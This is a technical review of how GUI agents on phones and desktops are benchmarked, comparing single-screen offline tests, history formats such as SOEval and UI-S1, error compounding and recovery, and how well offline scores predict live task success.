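People rarely set a slider to an exact value in one movement. They drag it, see 71%, and nudge it to 75%. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out such corrections, which makes it a poor estimate of what a live agent could achieve. The test is more relevant when the first value takes effect immediately, as when a slider controls a heater.

*Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that visual feedback can help an agent find a target. Its model, GUI-Cursor, sees a cursor at the point it has chosen and can move the cursor before committing. It found 58.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with professional desktop software, compared with 50.1% for GTA1-7B, which has the same base model but predicts a position in one step. Two steps were enough in 95% of cases. The two models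 were also trained differently, so the feedback may not account for the whole gain. Finding a button is also easier than setting a value.

Dragging is still difficult for agents when the screen changes as they drag. *ShowUI-π* (Hu, Lin and Shou, 2025) tested 505 drags, such as rotating a shape in PowerPoint or solving a visual puzzle. In the online version of the test, the agent receives a new recorded frame as it moves, provided it stays within about 20 pixels of a recorded path. OpenAI's Operator scored 13.27%, Google's Gemini-2.5-CUA scored 22.18%, and a small model that Hu and colleagues trained to adjust the cursor continuously scored 26.98%.

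A new screenshot helps only if the agent can read the control's state from it. In one of Wu and colleagues' live runs, the untrained OS-Atlas-7B was asked to turn on Wi-Fi that was already on. It described the switch as off and tapped it, which turned Wi-Fi off. It then kept tapping, switching Wi-Fi on and off until the run failed, even though it received a new screenshot each time.

A tester can check for this without a live device. In addition to the slider at 40%, the tester could show the agent screenshots of the same slider at 71%, 75% and 79%, each with the instruction to set it to 75%. The agent should move the slider up from 71%, leave it at 75% and move it down from 79%. An agent that does this but misses 75% on its first attempt from 40% could probably correct itself in use, while one that drags the slider when it is already at 75% would not stop at the right value.

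## What a single screenshot leaves out

A screenshot can show a slider's setting, but it can leave out other facts that determine the next action. Suppose a user tells an agent to "add two pizzas", and the current page has an "Add to cart" button but doesn't show what's in the cart. The agent should tap the button again if it has added one pizza, but stop if it has already added two. The screenshot and the instruction are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the right action.

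The number of pizzas in the cart is part of the hidden state, meaning the facts about the device, the app or the earlier steps that the current screenshot doesn't show. Hidden state affects scoring when two situations produce the same screenshot but require different actions. If a test contained both pizza cases equally often, an agent given only the screenshot and the instruction could match the reference action at most half the time, however well it read the screen.

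The agent could open the cart to check, which is sensible in both cases, although a test with one reference action would mark it wrong. But to benefit from checking, the agent needs some memory. If it has to return to the pizza page to add another and keeps no record of what it saw, it is back where it started and may well open the cart again.

### What else a screen can hide

The same problem arises in many ordinary tasks:

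- **Copied text.** An agent has to put an address into a message. It should paste if the address is on the clipboard, and go back to copy it if not.
- **Content out of view.** The bottom of a long form shows a "Submit" button. The agent should tap it if the fields further up are complete, and scroll up if they aren't.
- **A form already sent.** Some apps return to a blank form after sending. The agent should stop if it has just sent the form, and start typing if it hasn't.

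*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) notes that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by only a single character in the title bar. An agent that read screens better would have noticed the salt in XBOUND's example, but no agent could tell from a screenshot what is on the clipboard.

*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests world models, which predict the next screen instead of choosing an action, on 800 matched pairs from real Android apps. Both halves of a pair have the same screen and the same next action, but the action has a different result because some hidden state differs, such as the clipboard, the location of a file, the order of a list or the time left on a timer. Given only the screen and the action, two world models got both halves right in 0% of pairs, the only possible score for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input.

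Giving the models the full history helped much less than giving them the relevant hidden facts directly. With the history, they got about half of the clipboard pairs right, but at most 14% of the pairs of any other kind. They got 84% to 100% right when given the facts. The researchers hadn't trained these models to use a history, so agents trained to use one may do better. Still, a tester can't assume that an agent will use a fact just because it appears somewhere in the history.

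Most steps in recorded tasks don't depend heavily on the past. *Less is More* (2025) reports a pilot experiment with a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, fine-tuned on *Android in the Wild*. With only the current screen, the model got 62.5% of steps right. Adding four past actions raised this by 3.5 points, and adding the four matching screenshots raised it by another 3.0. These averages include many steps where the past doesn't matter, such as opening a search page, so the effect on a step like the second pizza could be far larger.

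### Four ways of supplying the past

Offline tests differ in what they tell the agent about earlier steps:

| History | What the agent receives about earlier steps | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | XBOUND |
| Recorded | The demonstrator's actions, often with the screens | Most offline tests |
| Rewritten | A record in which it took the default action, even if it chose another valid one | MobiBench |
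| Own, where it matches | Its own actions and reasoning for steps that match the recording, and the demonstrator's actions for the rest | SOEval |

Zhang and colleagues left out history on purpose. They had little choice, because most of their instructions come from a single screenshot, with no earlier steps. Supplying recorded history could also confuse the agent, for example if it shows someone searching for a song and the new instruction is to turn on shuffle.

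A recorded history matches its instruction, but it contains somebody else's actions, normally without mistakes or reasoning. In live use, the agent reads its own earlier output, including its errors. In *UI-S1*, Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the gap between good offline scores and poor live results to this mismatch. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same recordings in two ways. Training with the recorded history barely changed its success on AndroidWorld, from 14.9% to 15.7%, while training with its own history raised it to 30.4%. The second method also rewarded actions for their effect on later steps, so the history may not account for the whole gain.

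MobiBench's rewritten history matches the next screen, but the agent loses whatever it learned by choosing an action other than the default. If the agent opened the cart to count the pizzas and the default action was to tap "Add to cart", the history would include a tap the agent never made and omit the count.

### How SOEval builds its history

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, a paper from May 2026 that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, introduces semi-online evaluation, or SOEval. It works through a recording like this:

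1. The agent receives the instruction, the first recorded screen and an empty history.
2. It chooses an action, and a program compares that action with the reference.
3. If they match, the agent's own action and reasoning go into the history. If they don't, the demonstrator's action goes in instead.
4. The agent receives the next recorded screen, whatever it chose, together with the history so far. The process repeats until the end of the recording.

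Write *o*ₜ for the recorded screen at step *t*, *a*ₜ for the reference action, *â*ₜ for the agent's action and *r*ₜ for its reasoning. The history entry for that step is then:

- (*o*ₜ, *â*ₜ, *r*ₜ) if *â*ₜ = *a*ₜ
- (*o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) otherwise

In practice, the software may shorten these entries to fit what the model can accept.

Suppose the pizza recording has four steps: open the pizza page, tap "Add to cart", tap it again, and declare the task finished. The agent gets the first two right and notes at the second that this is the first of two pizzas. At the third step it receives that note but declares the task finished, so it loses the point. The history for the fourth step contains the agent's own notes for the first two steps and, in place of its mistake at the third, the demonstrator's tap with no note. From this history, the agent should work out that the cart now holds two pizzas.

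Lu and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the agent also keeps its own history but the test stops at the first mismatch. This is closer to a live run in which the agent can't recover from a mistake, but an agent that fails early is never tested on the later screens. SOEval scores every step, but it silently corrects the history after each mistake.

### How much the history changes scores

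The researchers compared SOEval with the recorded history on five sets of phone recordings. The table shows the average share of steps on which each model matched the reference:

| Model | Recorded history | SOEval | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.03% | 60.08% | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.52% | 54.84% | +0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 59.39% | 63.05% | +3.66 |
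| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 54.98% | 57.39% | +2.41 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.39% | 62.84% | +2.45 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.49% | 67.37% | +1.88 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 70.95% | 71.66% | +0.71 |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.09% | 76.16% | +2.07 |

The average gain is 1.7 points. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but the score of a ninth model in its appendix, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fell from 56.68% to 55.93%. The appendix also gives Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking a SOEval score of 57.66%, so that model's gain could be 3.1 points instead of 0.3. These changes are modest, though SOEval also tracks live success somewhat better than ordinary offline scoring.

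The researchers then mixed the two kinds of history in varying proportions for GUI-Owl-7B, across 800 settings. The model was more accurate when more of the entries were its own, and its own entries helped more in recent steps than in early ones. The researchers attribute the improvement to the history being closer to the model's usual working conditions.

But the model's own entries also contain more information. They come only from steps it got right and include its reasoning, whereas the recorded entries contain only an action. Equally detailed notes from another model might help just as much. Other studies also find that the form of the history matters. In MobiBench, Im and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 either its raw earlier output or a summary of each step written after seeing the resulting screen. The summaries raised its accuracy on single actions from 74.66% to 81.06%, and the share of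 tasks it passed from 32.68% to 42.72%. That is a bigger change than any in the SOEval table.

Written notes may help an agent more than past screenshots. In separate comparisons for one phone agent, *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) reports that showing the five most recent screens instead of one raised the success rate by 1.1 points, while adding written summaries to the five screens raised it by about 2.8. The report attributes the difference to how hard it is to tell from pixels how far a task has progressed and what the agent has already tried. On desktop tasks, *Mobile-Agent-v3* (2025) reports that GUI-Owl-7B improves steadily on OSWorld when given more past screenshots, so the best form of history probably depends on the agent and the task.

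### Decision diversity and decision stability

A small average change can hide large changes on individual steps. To measure these, the SOEval researchers sampled each model's answer 512 times on each of 3,438 steps, with the same screen and settings each time. They grouped answers that amounted to the same decision, such as taps close together on the screen, and computed two measures.

Decision stability is the share of samples that match the correct decision. Decision diversity is the entropy of the decisions, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of samples for each decision. Suppose an agent taps "Add to cart" in 384 of 512 samples and declares the task finished in the other 128. If tapping is correct, its stability is 75%. Its diversity is 0.56 using natural logarithms, the same as choosing evenly among about 1.75 decisions. An agent that declares the task finished in every sample has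 zero diversity and zero stability, because it makes the same wrong decision each time.

Switching from the recorded history to SOEval changed stability a lot on some steps. For GUI-Owl-7B, the average change was 45 points on steps where stability rose and 39 points on steps where it fell. For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the averages were 23 and 21 points. With 512 samples in each condition, chance would rarely change a step's stability by more than about 6 points, so these changes are effects of the history.

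The gains were mostly on steps where the model had been unreliable. These were typically late steps in long tasks, or steps where the agent had to remember a condition from the instruction, such as which shop to buy from. The losses were mostly on steps that were already reliable, often early in a task or where the final screen alone showed that the task was complete. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a 95% success rate can fall much further than it can rise. The researchers suggest that extra history can also distract a model from a decision it would otherwise get right.

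Diversity in an agent's answers is harder to interpret than stability. The answers may vary because the agent is unsure what an icon means, because several actions are valid, or because hidden state makes the right answer impossible to know. Sampling the same step with and without history would help separate these causes. If the agent splits its answers between adding and stopping when it has no history, but nearly always answers correctly when it has one, the missing history caused the split.

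Comparisons between models need more care because the researchers used each model's own settings for most of these tests. The temperature, which controls randomness, was 1.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.1 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The higher temperature would produce more varied answers even from the same model.

### Reasoning before a single action

Models that reason in writing before they act might be expected to do better on a difficult screen. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* finds that they often do worse. Four of its models can run with reasoning on or off. Averaging their step accuracy over the six tests with a recorded history gives:

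| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-SFT | 67.5% | 72.8% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 69.9% | 72.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 68.7% | 72.1% |

Reasoning lowered the score in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The three exceptions were all on CAGUI, a set of Chinese phone tasks. The Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL still scored lower than the Instruct versions under SOEval, so an unfamiliar history doesn't seem to be the cause of the lower scores.

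Reasoning made the models' decisions more varied. It helped on steps where they had been unreliable and hurt on steps where they had been reliable, and the losses outweighed the gains. When the researchers gave each model eight attempts and counted a step as correct if any attempt matched, the models did better with reasoning. That test is generous because a live agent can't take eight actions at once and keep the best, though it may be able to undo a wrong tap.

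GUI-Owl-7B sometimes chose an action that didn't follow from its reasoning. Three other models judged 10,000 of its answers and flagged about 25% for this mismatch. Only 18% of the flagged answers were correct, compared with 74% of the rest. In a hand-labelled check, however, the judges wrongly flagged 16% of consistent answers. If they made errors at the same rate across the 10,000 answers, the true share of mismatches would be closer to 12%. Difficult screens may also cause both the mismatches and the wrong answers, so fixing the mismatches wouldn't necessarily raise accuracy to 74%.

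Scoring may also account for some of the drop, if reasoning leads a model to valid actions that aren't in the recording. On MobiBench, which accepts such actions, Im and colleagues found a small benefit from reasoning. GPT-5.1 passed 40.55% of tasks with no reasoning, 39.17% with low effort and 44.29% with high effort. The high setting took 134 seconds per task instead of 43 and cost 69% more. The models also differ, so this doesn't prove that the scoring rule explains the contrast, but it is a good reason not to conclude that reasoning hurts GUI agents in general.

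### Testing with and without a past

The best argument for removing history is that doing so isolates what the agent gets from the screen. A recorded history of correct steps can reveal part of the answer, because it shows which route the demonstrator was taking. Without that history, an agent that taps the right control must have relied on the instruction and the screenshot, or on habits learned in training.

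The drawback is that some agents rarely work without an action history. The standard prompt for UI-TARS-1.5-7B describes the model's input as "a task and your action history, with screenshots". Zhang and colleagues kept the agents' usual prompts but removed the history. Every task starts with an empty history, but usually on a home screen or an app's front page. Halfway through a checkout, an empty history could mislead the agent about how much it has done.

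A tester could estimate how much the missing history lowers an agent's score by running AndroidControl's original recorded steps with and without their history. XBOUND's scores would be a fair guide to how well an agent reads screens if it lost 3 points without the history, but would mostly reflect the missing history if it lost 20. The loss could also differ between agents, which would affect their ranking. *Less is More* apparently trained a separate version of the model for each kind of history, which avoids this problem but isn't practical for testing finished agents.

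Without history, a test also can't show whether an agent remembers what it has done, avoids loops or knows when to stop. Agents often fail at these in long tasks. *AndroTMem* (2026) gives examples of agents that added an item to the cart unnecessarily, or went to comment again after posting a comment. The agents had the raw record of past screens and actions but failed to use it.

Supplying a correct history doesn't test all of this either. With the recorded, rewritten and SOEval histories, the recording moves forward whenever the test continues past a step, so an agent never has to deal with ineffective taps that leave it seeing the same screen three times. A history also can't include information that no screenshot captured. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes tasks in which decisive information appears and disappears between two screenshots.

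A tester can still use a frozen screen to test how an agent uses its memory by varying the history instead of the instruction. For the pizza page, one history would contain one tap on "Add to cart" and the other would contain two. The agent should add another pizza in the first case and stop in the second. An agent that ignores the history gives the same answer both times, so it would never get both cases right. The tester should also accept opening the cart as a correct answer if the history leaves any doubt about whether a tap worked.

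The same method works for loops. The tester could write a history in which the agent has already tapped a button three times without any change, and see whether it taps a fourth time. This would show whether the agent can leave a loop, though only a live run would show how often it enters one.

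## From correct actions to completed tasks

An agent that answers 90% of instructions correctly on frozen screens may not finish most tasks. Predicting its task success rate from that accuracy requires assumptions about how errors add up, whether they fall on the same screens, whether the agent can undo them, and whether it will meet screens like those in the test. Changing any one of these assumptions can move the predicted rate by tens of points.

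### How errors multiply

If each action has an independent probability *p* of being correct and one mistake ruins the task, an agent completes a *T*-step task with probability *p*ᵀ. An agent with 90% accuracy per action therefore completes 35% of ten-step tasks. At 95% accuracy, it completes 60%, and to complete 80% it needs 97.8% accuracy.

*UItron*, which describes a family of agents from the Chinese company Meituan, includes an offline test that comes close to these conditions. The test has 109 tasks in popular Chinese phone apps, with 545 recorded steps, or five per task. An agent passes a task offline only if every action matches the recording. The table compares the pass rates with the fifth power of each model's step accuracy and includes live results where available.

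| Model | Steps correct, offline | Tasks predicted from five independent steps | Tasks passed, offline | Tasks passed, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 75.1% | 24% | 22.4% | – |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4% | 28% | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 80.5% | 34% | 32.8% | – |
| UItron-7B | 82.7% | 39% | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 84.1% | 42% | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The simple formula predicts the offline results to within about five points and explains why a nine-point spread in step accuracy becomes a 25-point spread in task pass rates. But the agreement doesn't prove that errors are independent, because the tasks vary in length and different kinds of clustering can shift the pass rate in opposite directions and cancel out.

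### Where the errors fall

If a single mistake fails the task, an agent with an average step accuracy of 90% on ten-step tasks could pass anywhere from 0% to 90% of them. It passes none if it makes exactly one mistake in every task, and 90% if it does nine out of every ten tasks perfectly and gets every step of the tenth wrong.

A difficult screen lowers the task completion rate much more when many tasks share it than when only a few unusual tasks do. An agent that can't operate the search page of a music app may fail nearly every request for a particular song, even if it handles the player, the favourites list and the settings perfectly.

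Repeated sampling suggests that models get stuck on particular steps. In the 512-sample experiment in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking apparently matched the reference at least once on 87.75% of steps. It never matched on the other 12%, which random slips could hardly explain. Tasks averaged 8.2 steps, so they contained about one such step on average, and the model matched every step at least once in only 33.65% of tasks. Some of the unmatched steps probably have a wrong reference or a correct alternative that the reference doesn't list, so the share that would stop the agent is smaller.

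In live use, one mistake also makes the next more likely. *APPSim-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents in simulated apps, counted repeated actions in runs that reached their step limit. In 1,690 of these runs, the agent took the same action at least three times in a row, and in 1,347 at least five times. Only 0.44% of the runs that reached the limit succeeded, but that figure is low partly because an agent that finishes early doesn't reach the limit. The repetitions are better evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes, since an agent whose errors were independent would rarely make the same one five times in a row.

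Stronger agents get stuck less often. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the step limit in 33 runs and completed 50.27% of its tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it in 221 and completed 22.80%. Across the models, the correlation between success and the number of runs that reached the limit was −0.71. A single-screen test without a history can't detect this difference.

### Undoing mistakes

Many mistakes on a phone are easy to undo. If the agent opens the wrong album, it can go back and open the right one. If an agent is right with probability *p* at each step and undoes a share *r* of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. An agent that is right 90% of the time and undoes four in five of its mistakes has an effective accuracy of 98%, so it completes ten-step tasks 82% of the time instead of 35%.

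| Correct actions | No mistakes undone | Half undone | Four in five undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 35% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

An agent that gets 80% of its actions right and undoes four in five mistakes would therefore beat one that gets 90% right and undoes half. A test on frozen screens would rank them the other way round. The formula overstates the benefit of undoing mistakes, because doing so uses up steps and gives the agent more chances to go wrong. Some mistakes, such as sending a message to the wrong person, can't be undone.

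Recovery is common in live runs. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on physical Android phones. Its benchmark, GraceBench, has 169 tasks in ten apps. Each model attempted every task with a short instruction and with a detailed one, which gave 3,718 runs of up to 15 actions. An AI evaluator used video of each run to judge whether each step stayed on a useful route, left it, returned to it or changed nothing. Of the successful runs, 51.24% contained a deviation or a loop, so stopping each run at the first such problem would have turned about half of the successes into failures.

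GraceBench also measures recovery ability, which combines how often an agent returns to a useful route with how quickly it does so. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks of any model with both kinds of instruction, reaching 63.9% with one of them, but had the lowest recovery ability. Each agent is measured only on the deviations it made itself, and a model that rarely goes wrong may do so mainly in situations that are hard to get out of, so Sol's low score doesn't necessarily mean that it handles a given mistake worse than the other models. A fairer comparison would start every agent from the same wrong screen with the same history, which a tester could do on frozen screens as well as live ones.

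### Why live success can exceed offline success

Each live score in *UItron* is higher than the corresponding offline task score. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, for example, passed 29.3% of tasks offline and 38.9% live. *UItron* attributes the difference to agents recovering from errors.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. Only UI-TARS-1.5-7B clearly ran with the same weights in both tests. The UItron models' live scores come from versions that had additional reinforcement learning after the versions tested offline. That extra training could account for part or all of their improvement.

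The live test also had fewer tasks, because the developers dropped 23 of the 109 over problems such as failed logins. If UI-TARS-1.5-7B had failed all 23 offline, its offline score on the remaining 86 would be about 37%, almost the same as its live score. That is an extreme case, but no published breakdown rules it out. GPT-4o judged the live runs and could accept valid routes that the recordings don't contain, or pass a run that had failed.

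A cleaner test would run the same weights live on the same tasks, then check each successful run for mistakes that the agent undid. Successful runs that contain no mistakes but differ from the recording would measure the effect of valid actions missing from the recording, while those with corrected mistakes would measure recovery.

### Screens that follow a mistake

An agent can recover from a mistake only if it knows what to do on the screen that the mistake led to. The recordings behind most single-screen tests rarely contain such screens, because the people who made the recordings mostly knew which steps to take. For example, the recordings show the music app's search page with "Blue Train" typed correctly, but seldom show the results for a misspelled title or a menu opened unnecessarily.

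Imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions, has a well-known result about this problem. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If a learner has an average error rate of ε on the situations the expert meets, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the learner's total cost over *T* steps is at most the expert's cost plus *T*²ε. The extra term grows with the square of *T* because, after its first mistake, the learner may face situations unlike any in its training and get all the remaining steps wrong.

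The square comes from adding those remaining steps. If the error rate is ε at every step and the learner never recovers, a first mistake at step 1 makes all *T* actions wrong, a first mistake at step 2 makes *T* − 1 wrong, and so on. The expected number of wrong actions is at most ε(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1), or ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2. With an error rate of 1%, that is 0.55 wrong actions in a ten-step task and 2.1 in a twenty-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2. The general bound, *T*²ε, is about twice as high because it also allows for errors concentrated at the start.

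Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that the cost does grow this fast in some problems. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of *H* and ε*H*², where *H* is the number of steps. It is capped at *H* because a run can't contain more mistakes than steps.

However, the square applies to the number of wrong actions, not to the chance of failing the task. An imitator stays on the expert's route until its first mistake, so the chance that it ever leaves the route is at most *T*ε. At an error rate of 1%, that limit is 10% for ten steps and 20% for twenty. If one mistake is enough to fail the task, later actions can't make that result worse, but they can do other damage. An agent that keeps tapping on an unfamiliar page of a banking app may fail as many tasks as one that stops, but it is much more dangerous.

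Ross and colleagues also give a more favourable result for problems where mistakes are easy to recover from. If the expert could take over after any mistake and finish at an extra cost of no more than *u*, the learner's additional cost is at most *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Here ε must be the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. XBOUND's scores can't supply this rate because they come from AndroidControl's screens, which were recorded while humans did the tasks.

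A simple calculation shows roughly how much the missing screens matter. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time on the normal route, needs ten correct actions and has a limit of 15 actions. After a mistake, it has a fixed chance at each step of getting back to where it went wrong. It completes 88% of tasks if that chance is 90%, 66% if it is 30%, and 47% if it is 10%. In all three cases, the agent would score 90% on a frozen-screen test that used only the normal route.

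These are worst-case bounds and invented numbers, and many current agents learn from more than human demonstrations. DAgger, the remedy Ross and colleagues proposed, lets the learner act, has the expert label the situations it reaches, and retrains it with those labels included. Reinforcement learning on a live device also exposes an agent to the results of its own mistakes. Two agents with the same score on recorded screens may therefore differ greatly in how well they recover from mistakes, because only one has practised on the screens that follow them.

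A pilot experiment in *Dual Exam* (2026) tested how GPT-5.6 Sol responds when the world doesn't behave as expected. After each action, ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5 generated the next image in place of real software. The 150 cases included 15 with web pages and 15 with desktop software, and each allowed up to 20 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol completed none of them. When something on the screen was visibly inconsistent with the task or the earlier steps, it made a relevant check or correction within two actions in 6.7% of the web cases and 0.0% of the desktop cases, on average.

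The lack of any success is weak evidence of how GUI agents perform on real devices, because the generated screens were unreliable. They passed only 18.7% of the consistency checks on web pages and 22.9% on desktop software, so even a perfect agent might have failed. The low rate of correction is more relevant, since it suggests that the model often continued without addressing visible problems. But this rate comes from a single automated review of the runs, and real apps rarely replace one object with another between two taps. *Dual Exam* leaves open whether separate scores for the agent and the simulator can predict how the two perform together.

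### Six models offline and live

The best way to find out how much these problems matter is to compare offline and live scores for the same models, as the SOEval paper does for six. The offline scores are averages over five sets of phone recordings, with either the recorded history or a history that includes the model's own correct steps (SOEval). The live scores come from AndroidWorld.

| Model | Step accuracy, recorded history | Step accuracy, SOEval | Live tasks completed |
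|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 55.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 62.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 76.2% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 67.4% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 67.0% |

Models with similar offline scores can differ greatly in live use. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 2.2 points higher offline than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking with the recorded history, but it completes a quarter as many live tasks. Conversely, UI-Venus-Navi-72B leads GUI-Owl-7B by 8.6 points offline but performs equally well live. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 66% is about 4.4 points for a single run. The true live difference between UI-Venus-Navi-72B and GUI-Owl-7B could plausibly be ten points in either direction.

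The live scores are also far from what multiplying per-step accuracy would predict. At 65.5% per step, GUI-Owl-7B would complete about 1.5% of ten-step tasks if every offline error were real, independent and fatal. It completes 66.4% of tasks on AndroidWorld, which over ten steps would require an effective accuracy of 96% per step, so nearly nine in ten of its apparent errors would have to be harmless. Some of them are presumably valid actions missing from the recordings, and the agent can undo others. AndroidWorld's tasks and apps may also be easier for it than those in the recordings.

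The rank correlation between offline and live scores is 0.66, and with SOEval it is 0.77. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of at least 0.886 when there are only six models.

The improvement from 0.66 to 0.77 is even less certain than it looks, because it comes entirely from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking swapping places at the bottom of the ranking. The table uses the higher of the paper's two SOEval scores for the 4B model. With the lower score, 54.8%, the two models don't swap, and the correlation with SOEval is also 0.66.

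Another common measure, *R*², is the share of the variation in live scores explained by a straight line fitted to the offline scores. It is 0.48 with the recorded history and 0.62 with SOEval, though the SOEval figure falls to 0.54 with the lower score for the 4B model. Leaving out Qwen2.5-VL-3B raises the figure for the recorded history to 0.67. Because one model can change the result this much, the data can't establish which offline method predicts live success better. The researchers describe SOEval as an approximation, "not as a substitute for full online evaluation".

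### UI-S1's stricter measure

Lu and colleagues report a much stronger relationship for their own measure, Semi-Online Performance (SOP). They compute it by testing the agent on AndroidControl's recordings and stopping each task at the agent's first mismatch. Progress on a task is the share of its steps the agent completed before that point. An agent that gets the first four steps of a five-step task right and then fails has 80% progress but has not completed the task. SOP is the average of the mean progress and the share of tasks completed.

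Lu and colleagues report an *R*² of 0.934 between SOP and AndroidWorld, compared with 0.470 for ordinary step accuracy on AndroidControl and 0.398 for GUI Odyssey, a dataset of phone tasks that involve several apps. They conclude that SOP is an effective stand-in for live testing.

They don't state which models they used for the 0.934, and their published scores show a weaker relationship. Across the eleven models with both an SOP score and an AndroidWorld score, *R*² is 0.57. One outlier is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which is less than half a point ahead of the 7B version on SOP (14.0 against 13.6) but 9.5 points ahead on AndroidWorld (31.5% against 22.0%).

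Nine of the models also have an ordinary step accuracy score on AndroidControl. For these nine, *R*² is 0.71 with SOP and 0.50 with step accuracy. SOP still does better, which makes sense because it penalises early mistakes and uses the agent's own history. But five of the nine are versions of one model that Lu and colleagues trained or prompted, so there are fewer than nine independent comparisons.

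The *R*² for step accuracy also depends heavily on one model's score. Lu and colleagues list OS-Atlas-7B at 29.8% on AndroidControl, whereas *UItron* lists OS-Atlas at 71.2%, probably for a version with additional training on this kind of data. Using 71.2% instead would cut the *R*² from 0.50 to 0.17. Anyone combining scores from different papers would have to check that each model's offline and live results come from the same version.

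AgentCPM-GUI-8B is the clearest case of a model that is good at single steps and poor at live tasks. It gets 69.2% of AndroidControl's steps right, slightly more than UI-S1-7B's 68.2%, but completes only 16.4% of AndroidWorld's tasks, while UI-S1-7B completes 34.0%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to training on individual steps without the agent's own history.

Live tests also disagree with one another. On a set of 300 live tasks adapted from *Android in the Wild*, AgentCPM-GUI-8B completes 58.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B completes 49.0%. On AndroidWorld, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is ahead by 5.6 points. No single offline score could predict both rankings, so part of the weak correlation with AndroidWorld reflects its particular selection of tasks.

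### The same model after different training

Lu and colleagues' study gives a better-controlled comparison, because its five models are all versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and use the same prompt and action format.

| Version | Steps correct, AndroidControl | Steps correct, GUI Odyssey | Live tasks completed, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.7% | 52.4% | 14.9% |
| Trained on demonstrations | 56.1% | 43.2% | 21.7% |
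| Reinforcement learning, recorded history | 59.0% | 48.7% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, own history | 66.8% | 56.3% | 30.4% |
| Demonstrations, then own history (UI-S1-7B) | 68.2% | 59.5% | 34.0% |

AndroidControl ranks the five versions in almost the same order as AndroidWorld, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Only the version trained on demonstrations and the one trained with recorded history swap places. Their live scores differ by about seven tasks out of 116, which could be due to chance.

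GUI Odyssey is a less reliable predictor of live performance. Training on demonstrations lowered the model's GUI Odyssey score by 9.2 points but raised its live score by 6.8. Across these versions of the model, the rank correlation between GUI Odyssey and AndroidWorld scores is 0.6. So even when working with one model, a developer needs to check which recorded screens give scores that track performance on the live tasks that matter.

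The size of an offline improvement is also an unreliable guide to live improvement. Reinforcement learning with the recorded history added 6.3 points on AndroidControl but only 0.8 points live, which is less than one task. *GUI-Libra* reports, based on a theoretical argument and experiments, that offline scores predict live success better when a penalty during training keeps the model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, a model can change so much that it reaches screens where its offline accuracy no longer applies.

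Comparisons within a model family aren't necessarily controlled either. In the SOEval table, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct beats Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking by 5.9 points offline but trails it by 4.4 live. The live gap is only about five tasks, but reasoning could cause such a reversal by making the agent less consistent on easy steps and better at recovering from errors.

### Per-state scores and live results

All of these correlations use accuracy on recorded task steps. XBOUND's per-state scores cover many other instructions on each screen, so they could be better or worse predictors. Three of XBOUND's models have live results in other papers, which allows a rough check.

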